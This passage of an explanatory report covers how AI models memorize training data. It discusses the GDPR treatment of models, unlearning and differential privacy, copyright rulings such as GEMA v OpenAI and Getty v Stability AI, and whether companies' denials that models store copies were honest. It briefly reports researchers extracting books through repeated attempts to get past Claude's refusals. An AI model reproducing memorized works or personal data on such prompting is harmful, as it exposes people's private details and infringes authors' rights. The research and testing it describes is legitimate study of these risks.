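| Does the GDPR apply to the model itself? | No, only to training and to the inputs and outputs of the wider system | Yes, unless the developer can show that the model is anonymous |
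| Does unlawful training affect later use? | No | Possibly, if personal data remains in the model |

The last row could matter a lot to companies that buy models. If personal data remains in a model, the EDPB expects regulators to ask whether the buyer properly checked that the developer had not trained it unlawfully. If the developer has truly made the model anonymous, unlawful training should not affect the model's later operation.

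The evidence better supports the EDPB's view, because extraction results vary greatly between models and a single rule cannot reflect that. But the EDPB's opinion does not find that any particular model contains personal data. A developer can still argue that its model is anonymous, but it needs test results, not just a description of how tokens work.

### Guidance and complaints

German regulators did not all agree with Hamburg. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, Baden-Wuerttemberg's authority said in October 2024 that numerically coded data may identify a person. It told providers to assess whether third parties could obtain personal data from a system's output.

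France's regulator, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure. In July 2025, CNIL (2025) announced recommendations on when models fall under the GDPR, noting that they often do because they can memorize training data. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists warning signs for developers, including duplicated or unusual records, many parameters relative to the amount of training data, and fine-tuning on personal data. CNIL says a developer that finds such signs should usually attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods. A model without these signs may still have memorized some of its training data.

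The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains its own language model on publicly accessible data and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymized medical reports, in which codes replace patients' names. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public training data, but no medical data. The hospital can stop testing and treat the medical data as extractable too, or try stronger attacks to find out whether it is.

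The CNIL also lets a company build a system around a model that is not anonymous. If filters and access limits make extraction from the system unlikely enough, using the system may fall outside the GDPR, although the model itself does not. To rely on this, the company must always test the system. If someone later extracts personal data, the provider may have to report a breach within 72 hours, and in serious cases the CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model. The CNIL's *PANAME* describes a shared software library that the regulator and other French public bodies are working on to make testing cheaper.

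*Generative AI and data protection* describes a complaint that the privacy group noyb filed with the Austrian regulator in April 2024 because ChatGPT had given incorrect information about a person. OpenAI had neither corrected the information nor answered a request to disclose what data it was processing. A false answer is not evidence of memorization, since a model can invent one. But if the right to correction covers only outputs, the company can comply by blocking the answer without changing the model's weights.

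### The EU's definition of personal data

This depends on how the EU defines personal data, which has been under review. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission wanted to establish that data is not necessarily personal just because it could be used to identify someone. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

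Such a change could have helped companies argue that a model contains no personal data for them, because they lack the means to identify anyone in it. But the member states rejected it. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that their October 2026 position keeps the current definition and clarifies the rules on pseudonymized data.

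The European Parliament had not settled its own position by then, and final negotiations cannot begin until it does. The existing definition, on which the EDPB based its test, therefore remains in force for now. noyb's *Who in the EU Parliament fights for your privacy* (2026) analyzes more than 1,000 amendments that members proposed to the privacy parts of the package.

### Why deletion is hard

A model has no separate record of a person that a developer could find and delete. The Hamburg DPA wrote that developers cannot adjust specific parameters without putting the whole model's functioning at risk. It offered this as a description of the technology, but the same limitation is also why a right to erase data from weights would be so hard to honor. The only sure method is to delete the person's data from the training set and retrain from scratch, which takes months of computation for a large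 model.

Researchers have developed methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model so that it behaves more as if it had never been trained on certain data. One of them, UnDial, takes the model's own next-token predictions, lowers the scores of the tokens to be unlearned, and trains the model to match the altered predictions. This interferes less with the model's other abilities than older methods that trained it to do badly on the unwanted text. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) instead edits the model, targeting email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses from the Pile.

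Szep and colleagues applied UnDial to a fifth of the names in the discharge reports and then tested the model on other names. They compared it with differential privacy and with preference training, which rewards a model for withholding personal details. UnDial and preference training balanced privacy and performance more dependably than differential privacy did, and they worked best when an attacker sampled 32 answers to each prompt. The results of both methods depended on the quality and number of training examples.

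Making a model forget a person's details is difficult in practice. The developer must find every version of those details in the training data, including misspellings and copies on other websites, and keep a list of the same information it is supposed to delete.

Unlearning may also make information harder to extract without removing it. Liu and colleagues did not test unlearning, but their fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B brought back much of the text that assistant training had suppressed. An unlearned model could likewise pass a prefix-and-suffix test and still contain personal data, so passing does not prove that a company has erased the data. Unlearning is still useful because it can reduce the chance that users see someone's details.

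### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which limits each example's effect on the weights and adds noise during training, is the one method here that comes with a mathematical proof. Its guarantee compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record:

P(result in S, training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, training on D′) + δ

S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would output a certain phone number. Epsilon (ε) limits how many times more likely a result can become because of one record. If ε is 0, the record has no effect, and if ε is 2, one record can make a result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Delta (δ) is a small probability added to that limit, so developers try to keep it close to zero. The two numbers together are called the privacy budget.

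Google trained its 2025 model VaultGemma with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose one sequence contains a random ten-digit number, and a model trained without that sequence would have a one in 10 billion chance of producing the number in response to a given prompt. Training on the sequence can raise that chance to no more than about 8.5 in 10 billion. This limit holds for any prompt and any attack, including attacks not yet invented.

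Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly because the epsilons add up. If the same number appears in 10 sequences, the exponent becomes 20 and the limit on the chance rises to about 6%. With 12 sequences, the limit is above 100%, so there is no guarantee at all. These are worst cases, and the real chance may be much lower, but they help explain how Google could find no memorization in a uniform sample of passages while Diwan and colleagues extracted repeated ones.

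The guarantee also applies to each sequence rather than each person, so someone whose address appears on dozens of web pages has much weaker protection than someone mentioned once. The EDPB's test, however, requires the risk to be insignificant for each person. A developer could group the training data by person instead, but would first have to work out who each web page is about.

Differential privacy makes a model less capable, because the noise that hides individual records also obscures useful patterns. Google compared VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored about 11%, while the similarly sized Gemma 3 model scored about 40%. Many TriviaQA questions are about obscure facts, and differential privacy makes it hard for a model to learn facts that appear in only a few documents.

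The drawbacks of differential privacy may be easier to accept in fine-tuning, where a hospital can start from an ordinary model and protect only its own records. In the discharge-report experiment, Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy cut the number of outputs matching any name in the records by more than 60%, the largest reduction of the methods they tried. It didn't require a list of names to forget, but training was unstable, results varied considerably from run to run, and the models sometimes produced repetitive text. Fine-tuning this way also does not protect people whose details the original model had already memorized.

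## Copyright: is the model itself a copy?

A lawsuit over generative AI can involve three kinds of copying. The developer copies works to assemble and process its training data, the finished weights may contain copies of some of those works, and the model may output copies to users. Developers usually concede the first kind and defend it as lawful, and anyone can check for the third by reading the outputs. The existence claim concerns the second. If the weights contain a copy of a song or a novel, a company may infringe copyright by storing or distributing the model, even if no user ever asks for that work.

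Two courts ruled on whether a model is itself a copy within a week of each other in November 2025. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, and a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics. The courts had very different evidence, which explains much of their disagreement.

### Nine song lyrics in Munich

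GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine German authors. The songs included "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer." According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the ruling, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple queries, such as a request for the words of a named song.

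In its defense, OpenAI argued that its models do not store or copy specific training data, and that their parameters reflect what they learned from the training set as a whole. It also argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible for any copies in the answers.

The Munich Regional Court I rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. It compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Researchers draw the same inference from a long exact match. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the lyrics are "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o of the model behind ChatGPT.

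EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part." The court held that this covers text fixed in a model's parameters, even though the parameters yield only probabilities. A work counts as reproduced even if people can perceive it only with technical help. Running the model provides that help, much as a music player does for a sound file.

The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the company had selected the training data and designed and operated the models, while the users had only asked a simple question.

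GEMA won an injunction, damages, and a right to information about the use of the lyrics. Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, puts the damages at €4,620.70 and reports that the court found OpenAI at least negligent, because it had known about the risk of memorization since at least 2021. The court therefore refused to give the company six months to comply. It dismissed a smaller claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, so the ruling is not final.

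The decision covers only nine lyrics. The court did not need to decide whether the models contained any other work from the training data, and its reasoning would not help an author if no text from their book can be recovered from the weights.

### Why the exception for data mining failed

AI developers in the EU rely on an exception in the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. It allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. The directive defines mining as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations." AI companies describe training in almost the same words. The Munich court accepted that the exception can apply to language models in principle.

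The court then distinguished copies made for later analysis from copies that remain in the model. The exception allows the first kind, which a developer makes when converting works into a suitable format and loading them into memory. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court did not extend the exception to training the model itself. Authors receive no payment for data mining, which the court considered fair only because copies made for analysis don't interfere with their ability to exploit their work. A lyric that remains in the model and can be output on request interferes with that ability.

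Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court held that neither the memorized lyrics nor the outputs fell within the text and data mining exception in section 44b of the German Copyright Act. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that the lyrics were merely incidental to the enormous dataset.

Under this reasoning, a single training run can count as permitted analysis for most works and as unlawful reproduction for a few, and the developer finds out which only afterwards. The court put that risk on the developer. This is harsh, but only developers can do much to reduce the risk, by removing duplicates, using methods like the goldfish loss, and testing the trained model.

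### From lyrics to melodies

GEMA won a second case in the same court on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* lists "Daddy Cool," "Rasputin," "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" among the six works in the case and notes that Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them. The court held that training without a license infringes copyright if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. As in the OpenAI case, it found that the model had memorized the works and that the data-mining exception didn't cover this memorization.

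Judging copies is harder for music than for text. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the OpenAI case was about text generated from text, and the Suno case was about music generated from lyrics. If the user supplies the lyrics, as a tester supplies a prefix, only the music can be evidence of what the weights contain. No software can count matching tokens in a melody. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the judges did their own musicological analysis in a 143-page judgment.

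Copyright protects a recognizable melody even in a new arrangement, while researchers count something as memorized only if the output is an exact or near-exact copy. A court can therefore find infringement where a researcher would hesitate to call the output memorized. Still, a model that produces the melody of "Forever Young" when given the lyrics must have learned the connection between them.

The court ordered Suno to stop storing the six works "as parameters or other data structures inside the model," as PPC Land puts it, and to stop offering that model in Germany. Conventus Law reports that the court also applied US copyright law to the training that took place in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defense. The law firm CMS reports that Suno had obtained works by ripping them from streaming services, and that the judgment is not yet final.

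The same chamber of the court decided both Munich cases, so neither judgment independently confirms the other. No appeal court has yet upheld the chamber's reasoning.

### Getty Images in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, dropped much of its case against Stability AI. It had claimed that the company infringed copyright by training Stable Diffusion on Getty's pictures, but it withdrew this claim during the trial because, as Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette, it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about infringing outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts that had produced them.

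What remained was secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in unlawful copies that someone else may have made. IRIS Merlin, a legal database run by the European Audiovisual Observatory, sets out what Getty had to prove:

1. Someone had imported Stable Diffusion into the UK, or had possessed, sold, hired or offered it there.
2. The model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy."
3. Stability AI knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy.

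The second point decided the case. Under UK law, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying its photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On that reading, it does not matter whether the weights still contain any photograph.

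Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, like software on a server, but held that it must be a copy to count as an infringing copy. In an earlier English case, a judge had treated the memory chip in a games console as an infringing copy for as long as it held data from a pirated game. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held the photographs. The model "does not store any of those Copyright Works," she wrote, and its weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt."

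"Those Copyright Works" refers to Getty's works, so the finding is not a general endorsement of the existence claim. The experts agreed that the model can nearly copy some training images, but Getty's argument did not depend on showing that its own pictures were among them. The judge therefore had no reason to examine what follows when a photograph can be recovered from the weights. By her reasoning, a model that stores a work could be an infringing copy of it. The owner of one of the 109 images that Carlini and colleagues extracted would have a much stronger case than Getty had.

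Getty won a narrow point on trademarks because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty's watermark on generated pictures. This isn't evidence that the model had memorized any particular photograph, because the watermark appears on so many training images that a model can learn to draw it without retaining any one of them.

In December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy." According to Tobitt, the judge who granted it said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for intangible articles such as software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the November 2026 Court of Appeal hearing.

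The appeal may leave the question of memorization open whichever side wins. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy. If the Court of Appeal agrees, what the weights contain will hardly matter, because copying during training would be enough. If it disagrees, someone can still bring a new case with evidence that a model has memorized a specific work. Taylor Wessing (2026) says the court might also reach the same result as the High Court for different reasons.

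### A case in Delhi

The Indian news agency ANI has brought a similar dispute before the Delhi High Court. On 24 July 2026, at an interim stage of *ANI v OpenAI*, its claim about ChatGPT's outputs failed on the evidence. The court has yet to try whether OpenAI's models have memorized ANI's articles. Outputs are the main evidence of what a model contains, but the experiments on commercial systems showed that failing to find copied text in a chatbot's answers is weak evidence about its weights. The trial could therefore still turn out differently.

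### An opinion for the EU's highest court

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case at the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Advocate General delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates General give the judges independent advice before they decide a case, which the judges often follow but do not have to.

Like Company's complaint against Google is a poor test of memorization. The company, which runs Hungarian news sites, objected to a summary by Google's chatbot Gemini of an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The summary gave the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Gemini can also retrieve web pages while it answers, so even accurate wording would not have shown what was in its weights. Like Company relied on an EU right, separate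 from copyright, that protects press publishers against certain online uses of their publications, and it confirmed that it was not claiming copyright in the articles.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the two questions about training. According to the court's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

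Szpunar discussed the questions anyway, to assist the court. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) analyzes "the trained model in itself" separately from copying before and during training. Both analyses come under a heading stating that the use of protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. He warned that on such hypothetical matters he would sometimes express "a provisional view only" and might refine it in future cases. That part of the opinion does not bind the Court of Justice or any national court.

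Szpunar interpreted the data-mining exception more favorably to developers than the Munich court did. He considers training on protected works generally lawful under the exception, subject to two limits. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources or bypass technical protection, and that they must respect an owner's machine-readable opt-out.

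If the Court of Justice adopts this position, the ruling would undercut the Munich court's view that the exception does not cover training, but it would not necessarily make memorized copies lawful. The directive allows people to keep copies made under the exception only for as long as text and data mining requires. A developer would have to explain why text and data mining requires a complete song lyric to remain in a finished model.

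### What American courts have assumed

US courts have ruled on whether companies may train on copyrighted works, but those cases concern the copies in developers' datasets. Lemley and Cooper write in their 2026 article that American courts "have not yet confronted" whether a memorized work makes the weights a copy.

Some early plaintiffs did challenge the models themselves, but on the different theory that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on, meaning an adaptation like a translation or a film version. In 2023 Judge Chhabria called this "nonsensical" in *Kadrey v. Meta*, because nobody could understand Llama as an adaptation of the plaintiffs' books. His reasoning is convincing for most books in a training set, but it doesn't address a model that can recite one of them.

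The judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI* also dismissed the derivative-work claim at first. In August 2024, after the artists amended their complaint, he let them pursue the theory that Stable Diffusion contains protected works. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible and leaves the evidence for later, so he did not find that the model contains those works.

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, came closest to the issue but did not decide it. The authors who sued Anthropic contended that each trained model kept "compressed" copies of their books. Judge William Alsup wrote that "this order takes for granted" that point, but he still held that training the models was fair use. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup noted that Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public.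 He added that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

The ruling shows that a model can be a lawful copy, because fair use in the United States can excuse a copy in the weights just as it can excuse one in a training dataset. But the court only assumed for the sake of argument that Claude contained the books, so *Bartz* is not evidence that it did. The ruling also gives no legal support to the view that a model that outputs recognizable chapters would be lawful.

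Two days later, Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey* on the evidence that Llama would output no more than about 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. He used that evidence to decide whether Llama could substitute for the books, not whether its weights contained copies of them.

The US Copyright Office concluded in its May 2025 report that copying a model's weights may infringe the right of reproduction if the model has retained substantial protected expression from a work. The Office reasoned that when a model can output a work that was not in the prompt, the weights must contain the work's expression in some form. People who had no part in the training could therefore be liable for copying or distributing such a model.

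The Office treated safeguards separately. Effective limits on what users can get out of a model may strengthen a developer's fair use defense, but they don't change what is in the weights. This approach fits the experimental results better than a single rule for all models would. The report was a pre-publication version, and courts do not have to follow it.

The Third Circuit appeals court has since ruled on AI training in a case that Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw, brought against a legal research startup called Ross. The ruling may offer little guidance here. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case.

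Across these countries, the outcomes follow the evidence of memorization fairly closely:

| Case | Evidence of memorization | Outcome for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | Simple prompts produced lyrics from the training data | Unlawful reproduction; under appeal |
| *GEMA v Suno*, Munich, July 2026 | Relatively simple prompts reproduced the works | Unlawful reproduction; not final |
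| *Getty v Stability AI*, London, November 2025 | Getty's argument did not depend on its pictures being in the weights | Not an infringing copy; appealed |
| *ANI v OpenAI*, Delhi, July 2026 | Output claim failed on the interim evidence | Left for trial |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California, June 2025 | Court assumed that the model kept compressed copies | Not decided; training was fair use |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, California, June 2025 | At most about 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books | Not decided; training was fair use |

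No court in the table both found that a model had memorized a work and held that the model's weights were not a copy of it.

### How easily must the work come out?

US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device." Cooper and Grimmelmann apply this definition literally. A file of weights on a disk is a stable physical object, so if someone can reconstruct a substantial part of a book by running the model, the book is fixed in that object. They conclude that the model "is a copy of that training data." They add that a model containing only part of a work is still a copy in the legal sense.

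They also use this to answer a common comparison between AI models and video recorders. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders, which people could use to copy television programs, because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses. The comparison would fit a model that has memorized nothing from a film quite well. But video recorders did not come with films inside them, whereas a model that has memorized works already contains near-exact copies of parts of them when the developer distributes it.

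Lemley and Cooper are less sure that courts will apply the definition literally. (Cooper co-wrote both articles, with different colleagues. Lemley's past clients include Stability AI, Meta and, in *Bartz*, Anthropic.) A disk that holds a novel produces it whenever someone opens the file, but whether a language model produces it depends on the prompt and on chance. The question of whether something like that is a copy is new to American copyright law, and Lemley and Cooper find the statute and earlier cases "largely unhelpful."

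Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a functional approach and treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if it is "straightforward to extract" the work in outputs. But they call this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

The functional test gives a clear answer for some of the models in the extraction studies. Llama 3.1 70B would seem to count as a copy of *Harry Potter*, because the extraction run on that book was clearly straightforward. The same model would very probably not count as a copy of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which it had barely memorized.

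Many cases fall in between. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *Harry Potter*, but only after hundreds of attempts to get past its refusals. A court might not consider that straightforward, because few readers would bother, or it might, because software did the work automatically.

The test could also make a model's legal status depend on things outside the model. If judges consider the whole product, the same weights might be a copy when a company publishes them but not when it runs them behind a filter. A model could even become a copy when a researcher publishes a better prompt. This may be tolerable for a right that depends on what people can actually get from a model, but it is a strange way to decide what is stored on a disk.

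The functional approach explains the European results fairly well. The Munich court relied on the fact that simple prompts were enough to extract the works, and no one argued before the High Court that Getty's photographs could be extracted. Lemley and Cooper's prediction concerns American law, but judges elsewhere seem to have found similar evidence persuasive.

### Objections to treating memorization as copying

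*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) disputes Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument on technical grounds, contending that existing attacks that reconstruct training data do not necessarily show whether the model contains a "copy". This caution is justified for attacks that rely on short matches or elaborate prompts, but it is much less persuasive for the *Harry Potter* run, where the weights are the only realistic source of the text.

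The paper also draws on legal scholars who would exclude "non-expressive" uses from copyright. They argue that copyright should concern people's enjoyment of a work, not every technical copy a computer makes. A search engine, for example, copies web pages to index them, and nobody reads those copies for pleasure. This argument is a reasonable basis for allowing training in general, but it does little to defend a model's output of a memorized song lyric, because the user reads it as a lyric.

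In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik makes a related criticism of the first Munich ruling. He sees a disconnect between the law and the technology, and argues that the court mistook AI training for copying by treating incidental memorization as infringement. Developers generally do not want their models to memorize lyrics, and try to prevent it.

Intention matters to damages, and perhaps to how people should judge a company, but much less to whether a reproduction exists. EU law covers reproductions that are "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent," whether or not anyone intended them. It has a separate exception for temporary copies that a technical process needs, such as those a browser makes to display a page, but finished weights are not temporary. A post on the IPKat, the legal blog that also hosted Wyczik's article, discusses another Advocate General's 2026 opinion, which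 notes that incidental copies are still copies. The post describes this as a useful pointer for the debate on memorization, but suggests that the debate may be "inflated."

That suggestion has some force. If copying works into a training dataset already requires permission or an exception, owners can sue over the dataset without proving anything about the weights. But this often isn't practical, because the training may have taken place in another country, as in Getty's case, or a court may decide that it was lawful. The owner is then left to argue that the model itself is a copy.

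### What turns on the answer

The first consequence is that people other than the developer could be liable. Thousands of people and companies may download an open-weight model. If its weights contain an unlawful copy of a novel, each download makes another copy, and a website that hosts the file distributes it. A filter on the developer's own chatbot doesn't prevent this copying. Downstream users would need a defense, and they could have one, such as fair use in the United States.

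Liability can also depend on where the model is stored. The order against OpenAI covers storage on infrastructure in Germany, so OpenAI could partly comply by moving its servers abroad. Taylor Wessing describes a similar gap in the UK. Even if Getty wins its appeal, only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings the weights into the country. The web version runs on servers elsewhere and would presumably not infringe, although users get pictures from the same kind of model. The order against Suno is harder to avoid because it also prohibits offering the model in Germany.

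The most drastic remedy a US court may order for infringement is the destruction of unlawful copies and of the "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles that can be used to make them. Courts have used this power against counterfeit goods. In its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* has asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its works.

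A model might be at risk under this provision even if it is not itself a copy, because the provision also covers articles used to make copies. A court would first have to find that the copies were unlawful. Under the statute, it then "may" order destruction, but it could choose another reasonable way to dispose of the material.

Courts would have good reasons not to order a model destroyed, because nobody can simply cut one work out of a finished model. Destroying Stable Diffusion over the 109 extracted images would also eliminate all its lawful uses. An order to license the works, filter outputs or retrain the next version would do less damage, though filters would leave the copies in place and retraining is slow.

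*Bartz* settled before reaching that point. Alsup had ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its collection of pirated books was not. Under the settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy any model.

An injunction can have nearly the same effect as an order to destroy the model. A company that must stop storing a lyric in its parameters has to withdraw the model from the territory, replace it, or alter its weights and show that the model no longer outputs the lyric. The Munich court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA's claim was disproportionate. If the higher court upholds the ruling, developers will have to be able to identify which works their models have memorized, and the only known way to do that is to run extraction tests.

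## Were the statements honest?

A company can be wrong without being dishonest, so its words and motives need to be judged separately. A statement is false if it is untrue as its audience would understand it. It is true but misleading if it is accurate but gives the audience a wrong belief about something it has to decide. It is defensible if the evidence at the time supported what the audience would have understood it to mean. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows or believes it is false.

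OpenAI's comment to the US patent office was false but probably not a lie. The company wrote that nobody could read a particular web page from the training data by studying an AI system's outputs, although its own GPT-2 could already reproduce text from such pages. But the comment answered a request from October 2019, and researchers first extracted text from GPT-2 in December 2020. Carlini and colleagues wrote then that "the prevailing wisdom" had been that language models did not significantly memorize any particular training example.

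### What the companies could have known

By October 2023, when OpenAI and Google told the US Copyright Office that models hold no copies, their own employees had helped to show that models memorize training text. The GPT-2 study had twelve authors. Four worked at Google, and two, Ariel Herbert-Voss and Tom Brown, listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Herbert-Voss and Brown helped to propose the research question, and Herbert-Voss also helped to write the code that generated the samples. The 2022 study "Quantifying Memorization" had mostly Google Research authors.

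| Date | Research or warning | Company statement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | GPT-2 study, with authors from OpenAI and Google | |
| February 2022 | Carlini and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, find that GPT-J memorized at least 1% of its training data | |
| 30 August 2023 | Nasr and colleagues warn OpenAI that ChatGPT can output training data | |
| 30 October 2023 | | OpenAI: models "do not store copies"; Google: "no copy of the training data" |
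| 28 November 2023 | Nasr and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, publish the ChatGPT attack | |
| December 2023 | | OpenAI: models memorize training data "on rare occasions" |
| 2024 | | Google tells WIPO that models contain no copies |
| March 2025 | Google publishes memorization rates for Gemma 3 | |
| 9 September 2025 | Ahmed and colleagues notify four companies that they have extracted books | |
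| February 2026 | | Anthropic: its model does not store copies of specific datasets |

These dates show what each company could have known, but not whether the people who wrote its statements knew it. A company's lawyers may never read its research papers or hear about a warning sent to its security team.

The 2023 filings are better evidence. OpenAI and Google both qualified their denials there, so the writers knew that models sometimes reproduce training text. Outsiders cannot tell whether the writers also considered that text a copy stored in the model. If they believed that only an intact file counts as a copy, they were not lying.

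Anthropic is less likely to have been unaware of the evidence when it made its 2026 statement. The company was responding to the study in which Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of *1984* from Claude, and it had acknowledged the researchers' notice before they published. But how its spokespeople understood the word "store" is just as uncertain.

In a more serious allegation, several researchers told The Atlantic that company lawyers had censored or impeded research on memorization. None would discuss it on the record, for fear of retaliation, so readers cannot check it. Google's researchers did publish much of the work that contradicts Google's statements, and OpenAI helped confirm the results of the GPT-2 study. If the allegation is true, though, the companies knew more than the published papers show.

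### The companies' best defense

Most people take storing a copy of a book on a computer to mean having a file that opens as that book. Lemley and Cooper agree that weights do not work this way. In 2023, no court had decided whether weights can be a copy. The filings were legal advocacy, which readers expect to be one-sided, and some acknowledged memorization.

People in the field regularly say that weights store things, which weakens the argument from ordinary language. The U.S. Copyright Office quotes a 2020 paper on the ability of language models to "implicitly store and retrieve knowledge." Two of that paper's three authors, Adam Roberts and Colin Raffel, also worked on the GPT-2 study, which lists their affiliation as Google. Anthropic wrote in its filing that "inferences are stored in the model's weights." Storing knowledge is different from storing text, but the companies cannot argue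 that "store" refers only to files.

The statements are even harder to defend under the legal sense of "copy." Under the statute that the Copyright Office administers, an object can be a copy even if people need a machine to perceive the work in it. OpenAI could have argued that weights fall outside this definition, but it instead attributed the opposing view to a "misperception of the technology." Someone who thinks a model that can recite a novel contains a copy of it has not misunderstood the technology, even if they are wrong about the law.

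Anthropic also included a legal conclusion in its description of how training works, calling the model's parameters "unprotectable facts." That conclusion is doubtful for parameters that can output a song lyric. Anthropic was more candid elsewhere in the same filing, where it admitted that "determined parties" could evade its safeguards and get Claude to produce infringing outputs.

Advocates may emphasize their own side, but they may not make untrue statements of fact, especially to readers who depend on them for the facts. The Copyright Office did not have the weights and training data that OpenAI and Google had. Both companies also admitted in their filings that models sometimes output training text, which made the denials less misleading to anyone who read a whole filing but did not make them true.

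The defense is weakest for Google's statement to WIPO. Ramalho (2024) spoke in *WIPO Conversations on AI* as a senior copyright counsel at Google. Early in the talk, Ramalho said that a model does not make "bitwise copies" of its training data, which is accurate. In the closing summary, Ramalho dropped the qualifier and said that "there are no copies of training data in the model."

Ramalho also told the meeting that a model learns from all of its training content and not from any individual piece. GPT-2 had already reproduced random-looking strings that each occurred in only one training document. The published text of the talk does not mention memorization, so it includes none of the caveats in Google's 2023 filing. Ramalho did advise delegates against regulating how outputs are traced to training data.

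### Judging the main statements

The table applies the three labels to the wording and audience of each statement.

| Statement | Assessment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to the patent office: nobody can read a training page through a model's outputs | False, probably an honest mistake | GPT-2 could reproduce web text, but nobody had shown this yet |
| OpenAI and Google to the Copyright Office, 2023: no copies in the model | False | Models had output long training passages that were not in the prompt |
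| Anthropic to the Copyright Office, 2023: parameters, "not the content itself," compose the model | True but misleading | Parameters can encode content, as the filing partly conceded |
| Meta to the Copyright Office, 2023: one model memorized about 1% | Misleading | The study gave 1% as a minimum |
| OpenAI to the public, 2024: regurgitation is "a rare bug" | Defensible about ordinary chats, misleading about the weights | Safeguards hide much of what a model has memorized |
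| Google to WIPO, 2024: no copies in the model | False | Same evidence as in 2023, and no caveat |
| OpenAI to the White House, 2025: models do not replicate works by design | Defensible | It describes the aim of training |
| Brox in *Getty v Stability AI*: the weights cannot store all the training images | Defensible | The file is far too small |
| Anthropic to the *Financial Times*, 2026: no copies of specific datasets | True but misleading | A novel is only one item in a dataset, and Claude had output nearly all of several |

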